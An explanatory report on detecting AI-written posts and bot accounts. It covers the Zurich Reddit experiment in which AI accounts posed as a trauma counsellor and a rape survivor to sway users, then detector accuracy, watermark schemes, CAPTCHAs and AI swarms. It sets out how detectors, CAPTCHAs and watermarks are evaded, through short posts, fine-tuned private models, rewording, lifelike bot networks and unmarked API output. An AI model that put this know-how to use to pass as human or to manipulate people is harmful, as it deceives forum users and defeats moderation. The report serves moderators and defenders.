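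The researchers' statement that users never raised the suspicion of AI is weaker evidence than it sounds. The moderators' announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, assured users they could discuss these fake accounts without breaking the forum's Rule 3. Before then, a user who suspected an account was AI would apparently have risked breaking that rule by saying so in the thread. The user could have told the moderators privately, but the researchers wouldn't have seen that message.

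Many users may never have seen the comments. According to 404 Media, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the accounts' owners. The filters may have reacted to technical traces instead of the writing.

A researcher also read each comment before it was posted. The team said this was to stop harmful content and that they wrote none of the comments themselves, but a reviewer could also have caught an obvious mistake. And the accounts seldom had to keep up a conversation. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of their comments in 1,515 threads, so nearly every thread had only one.

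The comments had a recognisable pattern. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% claimed a personal identity, 75% appealed to outside sources and 93% contained disagreement or correction. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found that most made no claim to authority. The comparison isn't exact, since the human comments came from other threads and a language model did the labelling. But a reader who sees one well-argued comment from a supposed trauma counsellor has no way to notice that hundreds of others follow the same pattern.

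### What the researchers did wrong

None of the people whose opinions the accounts tried to change had agreed to take part, but the team told the profiling model that they had, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The moderators said the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

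The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Only a live test can show whether unsuspecting readers notice a machine, so the researchers had a point. But the moderators would have refused permission, and measuring detection didn't require a machine to pose as a rape survivor to people who had come for an honest argument.

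The university formally warned the principal investigator but maintained that the risks were minimal and the findings worth publishing. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the evidence for the persuasion rates is a short, anonymous abstract.

### People taken for machines

In the 2024 test, questioners mistook a third of the real people for machines. Jones and Bergen expect this error to become more common as people come to think more highly of AI, because a fluent or knowledgeable answer will no longer be a sign of a person. The rate is probably lower outside experiments, where people aren't looking for a machine.

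People were accusing others of being bots before chatbots could hold a discussion. *You are a Bot!* (2023) traced the accusation on Twitter in data going back to 2007, and raised the concern that users dismiss human opinions as "bot chatter". Sometimes the accused person gets no chance to answer. One Reddit thread collected for *RealityTest* (2026), from a dating app's forum, is titled "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me".

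Some people are probably mistaken for AI more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor falsely accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a similar accusation. The professor said such accusations were common among autistic people. These individual accounts don't show how much higher the risk is, but they fit the Finnish result. If readers treat loose grammar as a sign that a person wrote something, they will suspect people who write formally.

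Group judgement doesn't remove the bias. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) compared users' collective opinion with the known answer for 285 posts on r/RealOrAI, a forum where people try to tell whether images and videos are genuine. The community was right 72% of the time, better than most individuals in the experiments with text. But it called 55 of the 166 real posts AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated ones. About 42% of these posts were AI-generated. On a site where 5% were, only 11% of the community's accusations would be correct at the same error rates.

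### Does practice help?

Familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to make people much better at identifying them. In the three-party test and its 15-minute repeat, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found that people judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, and that training on text from GPT-3, an older model, raised accuracy only to about 55%.

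People who used language models every day for their own writing were an exception, according to the same summary. They recognised AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific features of the text. This doesn't necessarily contradict the chat results. An article gives a reader far more text than a handful of messages of at most 300 characters, and someone who edits a model's prose daily learns its patterns better than someone who uses it for other tasks. It is less clear whether such readers could recognise a model with a well-chosen persona on a forum.

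Participants in the three-party test also got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether practice with feedback would help. It might at least teach people not to treat typos as evidence that they are talking to a person.

### What this means for users' reports

Many forums rely on users to report suspicious accounts. If users of the forum described earlier, with 500 bots among its 10,000 accounts, judged every account as accurately as questioners did in the 2024 test, they would report 46% of the bots and 33% of the people. That would be 230 bots and 3,135 people, so about 7% of the reports would be correct, only slightly better than the 5% expected from picking accounts at random.

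Real users report far fewer accounts and presumably choose the ones they feel surest about, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. When questioners in that test mistook GPT-4 for a person, they were 73% confident on average. In Finland, judges who asked about personal memories and tastes were right slightly more often than wrong, but they were less confident than judges who didn't ask about these.

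Moderators shouldn't treat ten reports as ten independent pieces of evidence, because ten users who all think formal writing comes from machines will all report the same formal writer. A report is more useful if it points to something a moderator can check, such as an account that claims to be a nurse in one thread and a lawyer in another. Moderators also have to look for patterns across accounts themselves, because a forum full of well-prompted agents may produce no reports. For example, the moderators of r/changemyview found out about the experiment with AI accounts on their forum when the researchers wrote to them.

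## Can software still tell, from the text or the account?

Given a few hundred words, the best commercial detectors now recognise ordinary chatbot prose almost every time and seldom mistake a person's writing for it. They are much less reliable on short posts and on text from models set up to write like a particular person or community. An account's history is harder to fake than its prose, but the studies reporting the highest accuracy from account history used old or simulated accounts.

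### How a text classifier works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they mostly choose tokens that are likely to come next. Some detectors therefore run a passage through a language model, measure how probable each token is given the ones before it, and flag the passage if the wording is too predictable. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the passage is more probable than similar passages with different words. Binoculars uses two language models, which helps it allow for subjects that make any text hard to predict.

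Other detectors learn from examples, as Botometer did with accounts. Developers train a neural network on human and machine passages until it can tell them apart. Pangram, one such detector, splits a document into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a verdict, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

Both kinds of detector estimate only who composed the words, and sometimes a person and a chatbot composed them together. Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, have a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is less reliable than their "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but they wrongly flagged many more when "mixed" also counted as an accusation. For GPTZero,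 counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting low-confidence ones raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

### Two early failures

OpenAI released a classifier for detecting machine-written text in January 2023. On the company's test texts, it flagged 26% of machine writing and 9% of human writing. At those rates, if machines wrote 5% of the texts on a forum, only 13% of the texts it flagged would be machine-written. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

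The same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Their paper, *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of common words, which makes their text more predictable and so more likely to be flagged. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

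### What the newer tests found

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number from each of four language models. The passages ranged from extracts of novels, nearly 1,000 words long on average, to Amazon reviews of about 80 words. Pangram flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages in any genre as machine-written and missed at most 2% of the machine ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai each flagged up to about 2% of the human passages. GPTZero missed up to 7% of the machine ones, and Originality.ai up to 4.5%. The open-source detector, trained on text from the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

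These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector in each genre using the same passages they then scored. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, but a moderator has to choose one without knowing which passages are AI-written. However, Pangram also did well at fixed thresholds on medium and long passages.

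Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors. It used each detector's verdict at its default setting, as most moderators would. It then had three leading models read five passages by each author and write a new piece in the same style. The models also wrote about each piece's topic from a short prompt, with no author to imitate.

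| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI missed | Style-imitating AI missed | Style-imitating scientific text missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

A detector that makes no mistakes on 495 passages could still have an actual false positive rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat more here because the passages came in groups by the same author. That is still a large improvement on 2023. Even when someone shows a model a few samples of the desired style, the best of these detectors catches nine in ten of the model's passages.

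Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers* tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong, but an editor using only one detector would have reached a different conclusion about 118 articles depending on which one they chose.

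It is less clear whether newer tools still penalise non-native writers. Pangram's developers reported in 2024 that their detector did not, but they had an interest in that result. Jabarian and Imas sorted their results by genre and model, and Epoch AI chose well-known authors, so neither test was designed to find this bias. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) still lists the bias as a known problem, and cites a 2026 study of 13 detectors whose false positive rates on human text ranged from 0% to 100%. A low rate for Pangram is therefore weak evidence that the detector a particular forum uses also has a low rate.

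### Short posts

Detectors that work from probabilities add up evidence token by token, so a short post provides little of it. *How Short Is Too Short?* points out that the scores of human texts also vary more widely as the texts get shorter, so a threshold that rarely misclassifies long human texts can misclassify many short ones. It proposes that detectors return "not enough text" instead of a guess.

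*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors on 50-word texts, with thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives. At that length, Fast-DetectGPT's true positive rate fell from 72% to 32%. The rate for RADAR, a trained detector, rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts. Binoculars was stable at every length, although rewording the documents cut its true positive rate from 74% to 30%.

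The share of flags that would be right if machines wrote 5% of the texts shows how much these differences matter. The tests used different material, so the comparison is rough:

| Detector and text | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26% | 9% | 13% |
| RADAR, 50 words | 74% | 61% | 6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, 50 words | 32% | 1% | 63% |
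| Pangram, 500 words imitating an author | 90% | 0.6% (assumed) | 89% |

Length also mattered in other tests. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut student essays from about 300 words to 50, and every detector it tried got worse. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that its best detector's AUC was about 7.5% higher on messages of more than 150 characters than on messages of 50. It also found text from larger models harder to detect. Jabarian and Imas, however, report that Pangram largely kept its accuracy on passages under 50 words, though they judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for passages that short.

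Most of these researchers tested detectors on text from models that anybody can use. But an operator can fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of the writing they want) and keep the result private. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) simulated a reasonably capable attacker and produced 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could identify the posts when the detectors' developers had access to the models that generated them. Without access to the fine-tuned models, detectors performed much worse, and a study with human readers confirmed the result. Fine-tuning has already been used in practice on Reddit, where the Zurich researchers' "community-aligned" accounts used a model fine-tuned on comments from the forum.

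A good detector can give a moderator some evidence about whether AI wrote a long comment in r/changemyview. It is much less useful on a two-line reply, and a low count of flagged posts doesn't rule out a campaign that uses its own model.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Better detectors may not solve this, because they can use only the differences that exist between human and machine text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, put a ceiling on the performance of any detector:

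AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, also called AUC, is the area under the ROC curve. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart people and the model are as sources of text. For any set of possible texts, each source has some probability of producing a text in that set, and TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

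The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so if its false positive rate is *x*, its true positive rate is at most *x* + TV, and never more than 1. Plotting this upper limit for every *x* from 0 to 1 and measuring the area under it gives the formula.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A detector held to 1% false positives could then catch at most 11% of machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people, so detection must eventually fail.

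The formula doesn't determine how large TV is now, but Epoch AI's results suggest that it is still large for long passages. Pangram caught 90% of the style-imitating texts and flagged no human ones, so TV in that setting must be around 0.9 or higher, allowing for sampling error. At 0.9, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.995. TV is smaller for short posts, because shortening a text can only remove evidence.

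Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can look at more than one text. If the two sources differ at all, TV for a collection of independent texts from the same source approaches 1 as the collection grows. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of people's, which gives a TV of 0.1 for one post. A moderator could flag every account that shows the habit in more than half of its posts. With 100 posts from each account, this would catch about 82% of the machines and wrongly flag 13% of the people. With 500 posts, it would catch 99% and wrongly flag 1%.

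The argument is correct, but it applies only when a moderator has many posts and already knows they come from one source. The 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment posted 1,783 comments, or about 52 each. An operator can spread the same output over more accounts, and a moderator who doesn't know that those accounts are linked can't combine their posts.

The example also ignores differences between people. If a person writes with the machine-like habit in 55% of her posts, collecting more of her posts raises the detector's estimate of the probability that she is a machine. This is most likely to happen to people whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's, such as some non-native and autistic writers.

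### What an account still gives away

Account detectors can use the text of posts, their timing, and the account's history and connections. Of these signals, language agents change the text most. The bots of the 2010s were easy to spot partly because their operators reused templates, but an operator can now have a model write every post from scratch.

Timing is also easy to disguise, even without a language model, because simple software can add random delays. It is harder to hide that a group of accounts keeps joining the same arguments on the same side, though real supporters of a cause do that too.

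An account's history is harder to fake than its text, because nobody can give a new account years of ordinary posts. But an operator can prepare accounts years in advance or buy old ones. A sudden change from posting about a hobby to posting about politics every day may reveal that an account was bought.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well account data alone could identify bots, using 1,387 human and 1,045 bot accounts on Twitter. One classifier used 24 features that don't depend on what an account posts, such as its age, its follower counts and the digits in its name. It had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for a classifier using text and 0.981 for one using both. In a separate test, the account-only classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of people and missed 11.8% of bots. At those error rates, on a forum where 5% of accounts were bots, 58%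 of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

Katyal then altered the bots' posts so that their links, hashtags and capital letters matched those of human posts. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The history classifier's necessarily stayed at 0.981, because it didn't use the posts. The text classifier was also a weak baseline, because it used only a profile description and one post per account, and measured features such as length and the number of exclamation marks.

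A bigger problem is that the accounts date from 2017 and 2018, before bots could use modern language models. The human accounts were also unusual. Twitter had verified 46% of them, and a typical one had roughly 10,000 followers, versus fewer than 200 for a typical bot. Leaving out the verification badge and other profile details barely lowered the score, but well-known people also tend to have old accounts and large followings. The classifier may have learned to tell bots from well-known people rather than from the ordinary new members a moderator more often has to judge.

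*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for bots that use language models. It reads an account's profile and runs two AI-text detectors on its posts. It also writes the account's activity as a string of letters, with a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies, and compresses the string as if making a zip file. A repetitive string shrinks more than a varied one, so the compressed size shows how mechanical the behaviour is.

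TRACE-Bot was 98.5% accurate on Fox8-23, a collection of 1,140 bots and 1,140 people on Twitter. It was 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24, which has 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 people. Wang and colleagues credit the combination of signals, but their own results for each kind of data suggest otherwise:

| Data used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
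| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posting behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

With profile data alone, the detector did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. This could mean that profiles are hard to fake, as Katyal's argument would predict, or that the datasets share the fault Hays and colleagues found in older benchmarks, where a model can score well by learning which collection an account came from. In Fox8-23, the human accounts came from collections made in 2019 or earlier and the bots from 2023, and profile data includes the date an account was created. In BotSim-24, the bots' profiles came from a simulation. Neither test shows how well the detector would separate people from bots that joined the same site in the same month.

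An account's connections used to be hard to fake because an operator can make bots follow one another but can't make strangers follow them back. In earlier simulated networks of language-model bots, many accounts were also linked to nobody. Graph neural networks, which classify an account partly by the accounts it is linked to, could detect these bots.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, tried to remove that weakness. Their system, GraphMind, trains a language model on how people on Twitter connect, so that its bots form a more lifelike network. They mixed 1,000 of these bots with 1,000 human accounts and ran existing detectors that they had trained on other Twitter data. The graph detectors were 60% to 77% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The same detectors scored 71% to 90% on two earlier bot simulations. When Bu and colleagues switched off the parts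 of GraphMind that shaped the network, the three graph detectors they retested scored about 86% to 88%, so the bots' connections had caused the lower accuracy.

The comparison has limits. The graph detectors were only 74% to 82% accurate on the Twitter data they were trained on, so GraphMind explains only part of their poor performance. Several of the published scores for detectors using profile data are identical to those for a different set of bots, which may be a copying error, so they are best ignored. The bots also operated in a simulation, where they never had to pass a platform's sign-up checks or persuade a real person to follow them. Still, GraphMind shows that a lifelike pattern of connections among accounts is now weak evidence that they belong to people. Links from long-standing members whom a moderator has other reasons to trust are still difficult for bots to get.

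### CAPTCHAs

Websites can also test visitors before letting them post. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes a CAPTCHA as originally a puzzle that was easy for a person to solve and hard for a program. People have since lost that advantage. Commercial services advertise solutions to ordinary image puzzles for between 50 cents and a dollar per thousand, with human workers helping when software fails. In a 2023 study of 1,400 people that Rijo cites, software solved distorted-text puzzles almost every time, while people solved 50% to 84% of them.

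Many sites have therefore replaced the puzzle with a score that visitors never see. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 suggest a person, and most sites set the cutoff at 0.5. Such systems analyze the visitor's cursor movements and typing, as well as the browser, the internet address and any cookies already on the device.

Developers originally designed bot checks to stop simple scripts, but an AI agent can operate a real browser. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible systems, including its own. Each system was tested on 150 bot sessions, a third of them with AI agents. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the bots. Roundtable's product came first, but the company's interest in the outcome is a reason for caution about that ranking.

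Systems that tracked how the visitor typed and moved did better than those that mainly examined the device. Device checks could catch simple bots using fake browsers but had difficulty detecting AI agents using real ones. The agents' behaviour still made them detectable, because they clicked too precisely and reacted too evenly. The test included no human visitors, so a system that blocked everybody would have scored 100%.

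University researchers with no product of their own in the test reached a similar view of puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) found that commercial solving services always got past puzzles but beat reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time. The reCAPTCHA v3 result depended heavily on whether the visitor's browser and account looked established.

Some capable models still struggle with CAPTCHA puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a powerful Claude model, available only to selected users, that had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. It kept going over the same images until the challenge expired. The account describes one incident from an Anthropic security report, also covered in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), and gives no failure rate. Roundtable noticed that many agents refuse to try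 CAPTCHAs, but that most could easily solve the ones they attempted. A site that relies on these refusals depends on the policy of the company that made the agent, and an operator can choose a different model.

Even a perfect CAPTCHA would only check whether a person was at the keyboard during the test. Someone can open an account by hand in a minute and let an agent write everything afterwards. Repeating the test before every post would make this harder, but it would also annoy other users, and some of them would fail.

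### Swarms

Most of these detectors judge one account at a time or look for groups that behave too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues warn of operations built to evade both methods. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, and adapt as people respond. The agents work across several platforms with little human supervision.

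Schroeder and colleagues point to the limits of earlier campaigns, such as the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People ran it, so it was slow and expensive to adjust. They argue that a swarm of AI agents could try many versions of a message, see which ones drew a response and spread those within minutes. It could also keep its accounts in a community for months before promoting any message.

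If each agent has its own style, interests and posting hours, the similarities that exposed cruder campaigns become much weaker. The agents still serve a common purpose, so platforms could look for accounts that gradually converge on the same message. But real grassroots movements also converge this way, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate such movements. They recommend constant monitoring with public audits, and simulations in which researchers test detectors against their own swarms. They aim to make manipulation riskier and more expensive, since they don't think anyone can prevent it completely.

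Each of these abilities exists separately, but that doesn't show anyone has combined them in a working campaign. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, reports "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Small models on ordinary computers can already cut the cost of writing political posts for invented characters, but their use in real coordinated campaigns is untested. A successful swarm would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against swarms than it would be against cruder bots, but it doesn't support the claim that swarms are already common.

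According to the later paper, operations that mix people and AI are likely to appear before fully automatic ones. People would supply local knowledge, judgement and access to platforms, and the models would supply translation, volume and variety. These mixed operations would be harder to detect in some respects, because a person could open the accounts, pass the CAPTCHAs and step in to answer awkward questions, while software wrote several thousand posts.

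## How do text watermarks work, and what can they show?

A company that runs a language model can deliberately mark its text by tying the model's word choices to a secret key, whereas the detectors described so far depend on traces that a machine or its operator leaves by accident. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 that they would mark text this way to comply with a new EU law. Such marks are fairly reliable on a few hundred words of unedited text, but people running fake accounts can easily avoid them.

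### Tilting the choice of words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both good continuations, and it hardly matters which one comes next. A watermark uses many such choices.

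Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the simplest schemes in 2023. The software takes three steps for each new token:

1. It combines the secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a "red list", which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token, then draws the next token as usual.

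Suppose γ is 0.5 and the software adds 0.62 to each green score, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 1.86. If the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely and only "overcast" is green, it will pick "overcast" 65% of the time. When the preceding word is different, the lists change and "grey" may be green instead, so the model doesn't noticeably favor either word overall.

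To test a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone writing without the key will choose green tokens about half the time by luck. If *G* of the text's *T* tokens are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance. If 130 of 200 tokens are green (65%), there are 30 more than expected, the standard deviation is 7.1 and *z* is 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. A 30-token post with the same 65% has a *z* of only 1.6, which about one unmarked post in 20 would reach. When 65% of tokens are green, *z* equals 0.3√*T*, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text.

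Unlike classifiers that judge style, this test uses random lists, so its false positive rate doesn't depend on how a person writes. Among people who didn't use AI, the detector is no more likely to flag formal or non-native writers than anyone else. The formula assumes that the tokens are independent, so the detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

### Marking text without changing the odds

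Green lists change the model's probabilities slightly, which can make its writing a little worse. Other schemes keep the probabilities and change only the source of randomness. One is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic based Claude's watermark on it.

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). The software draws several candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so the same token can appear more than once. It gives each candidate a number called a g-value, calculated from the key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds. The candidate with the higher g-value in each pair advances, and the final winner becomes the next token.

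The simplest case is a single round with two candidates and g-values of 0 or 1. Suppose the model again gives "overcast" and "grey" equal probability, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Overcast" wins unless both draws were "grey", so it is chosen 75% of the time. In another context the values may be reversed, and "overcast" is then chosen 25% of the time. Averaged over all possible g-values, its probability is still 50%.

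The detector recalculates the g-value of each token in a text and takes the average. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In the one-round example, marked text averages

0.5 + 0.25 × (the chance that the two draws differ)

which is 0.625 for an even choice between two words. If the model is 99% sure of the next token, the two draws are almost always the same and the average is only 0.505. This is why every scheme of this kind has trouble with predictable text. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark has no choice to influence.

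SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that changes the probabilities, as a green list does. Even the setting that leaves them unchanged makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike if the key never varies.

Many Claude users objected that a watermark would make its writing or code worse. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On code, the share of correct answers fell by three percentage points for one model and didn't measurably change for the other, but the detector identified marked code little better than chance. These results make serious damage to Claude's prose unlikely, but neither study included Claude, and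 only Anthropic can compare Claude's answers with and without the mark.

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, also preserves the average probabilities. As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into blocks and give them random scores, then favours high-scoring blocks when choosing tokens. An "entropy budget" limits how far the key can determine the model's choices. This leaves some ordinary randomness, so the model repeats itself less than it would if the key determined every token.

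Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this design makes the watermark harder to detect in predictable text. Let ε be the share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing, and Δ the probability that the next token isn't the model's first choice. For a text of *n* tokens, and leaving out constant factors, a detector can find the basic version of textGrain only if εΔ is well above 1/√*n*. For Gumbel-max, an earlier scheme by Scott Aaronson in which the key determines every token, ε√Δ has to be well above 1/√*n*. If Δ is 0.01, a detector needs about 100 times as much text for textGrain as for Gumbel-max. The gap mostly disappears when Δ is large. Editing affects both schemes equally, and if it removes half the marked tokens, a detector needs four times as much text.

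### The European duty to mark text

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but did not release it. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI considered the watermark "trivial" to bypass, for example by having another model rewrite the text. The company also worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. A detector would correctly flag their text, but readers might then dismiss what they had to say.

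Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. A later regulation, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A provider that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

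The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Its section for providers covers marking and detection, and calls for methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The code is voluntary and adds no legal duties, but signing it gives companies a simpler way to show that they follow the law. About 190 organisations had signed by 2 August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

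The two companies' plans differ in ways that matter to anyone hoping to find machine-written comments:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Scheme | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Marked by default | All text from new Claude models, worldwide | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU |
| Developers using the API | Marked, with no way to switch it off | Unmarked unless the developer switches it on |
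| Who can test a text | Anthropic has promised a detection API | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the mark to one region. It also goes further than the law requires. The Act exempts standard editing help such as grammar correction, but Anthropic marks whatever the model writes (The Next Web, 2026).

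OpenAI's choices about text watermarking leave a large gap. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the company as saying it isn't making the watermark "a global default at launch". Someone running fake accounts through the API can leave it off. OpenAI is cautious partly because of how it views the technology, which its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes as early and having significant limitations.

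These announcements don't show which companies had met the December deadline. Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it is still working on models released before August. OpenAI said on 5 October that its EU rollout would take several weeks. Companies that sign the code promise to mark text, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept that promise without access to its detector.

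Few people have access to watermark detectors. OpenAI considers applications for access case by case, and its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. Anthropic said in August that its detection API would come soon, but *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people still couldn't test for the mark in late November. Each company has its own key, so a moderator checking a comment would have to test it with every company's detector.

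### Short posts and small edits

OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It found the mark much less often in mathematics, where there is less choice of words. If 5% of the texts on a forum carried the mark and the detector performed as it did on psychology, 81% of its flags on 200-token passages would be correct. That share is much higher than for most detectors discussed earlier, but many forum posts are shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

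By a rough estimate from the same figures, a detector that finds 80% of 200-token passages would find about 14% of 30-token posts. This assumes that textGrain's signal grows with the square root of length, as in the green-list scheme. A moderator could do better by testing an account's posts together. In the green-list example, ten 30-token posts would have a combined *z* of 5.2. The moderator would need access to the detector and, as with detectors that judge style, would have to know which posts belong together.

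A 1% false positive rate is also too high for a large consultation. If residents had written all 20,000 emails to the South Coast air regulator themselves, a detector with that rate would have flagged about 200 of them. Requiring a *z* of at least 4 would reduce that to one or none, but a text that is 65% green typically needs about 180 tokens to score that high. To avoid false accusations, the regulator would have to accept missing most of the short machine-written emails.

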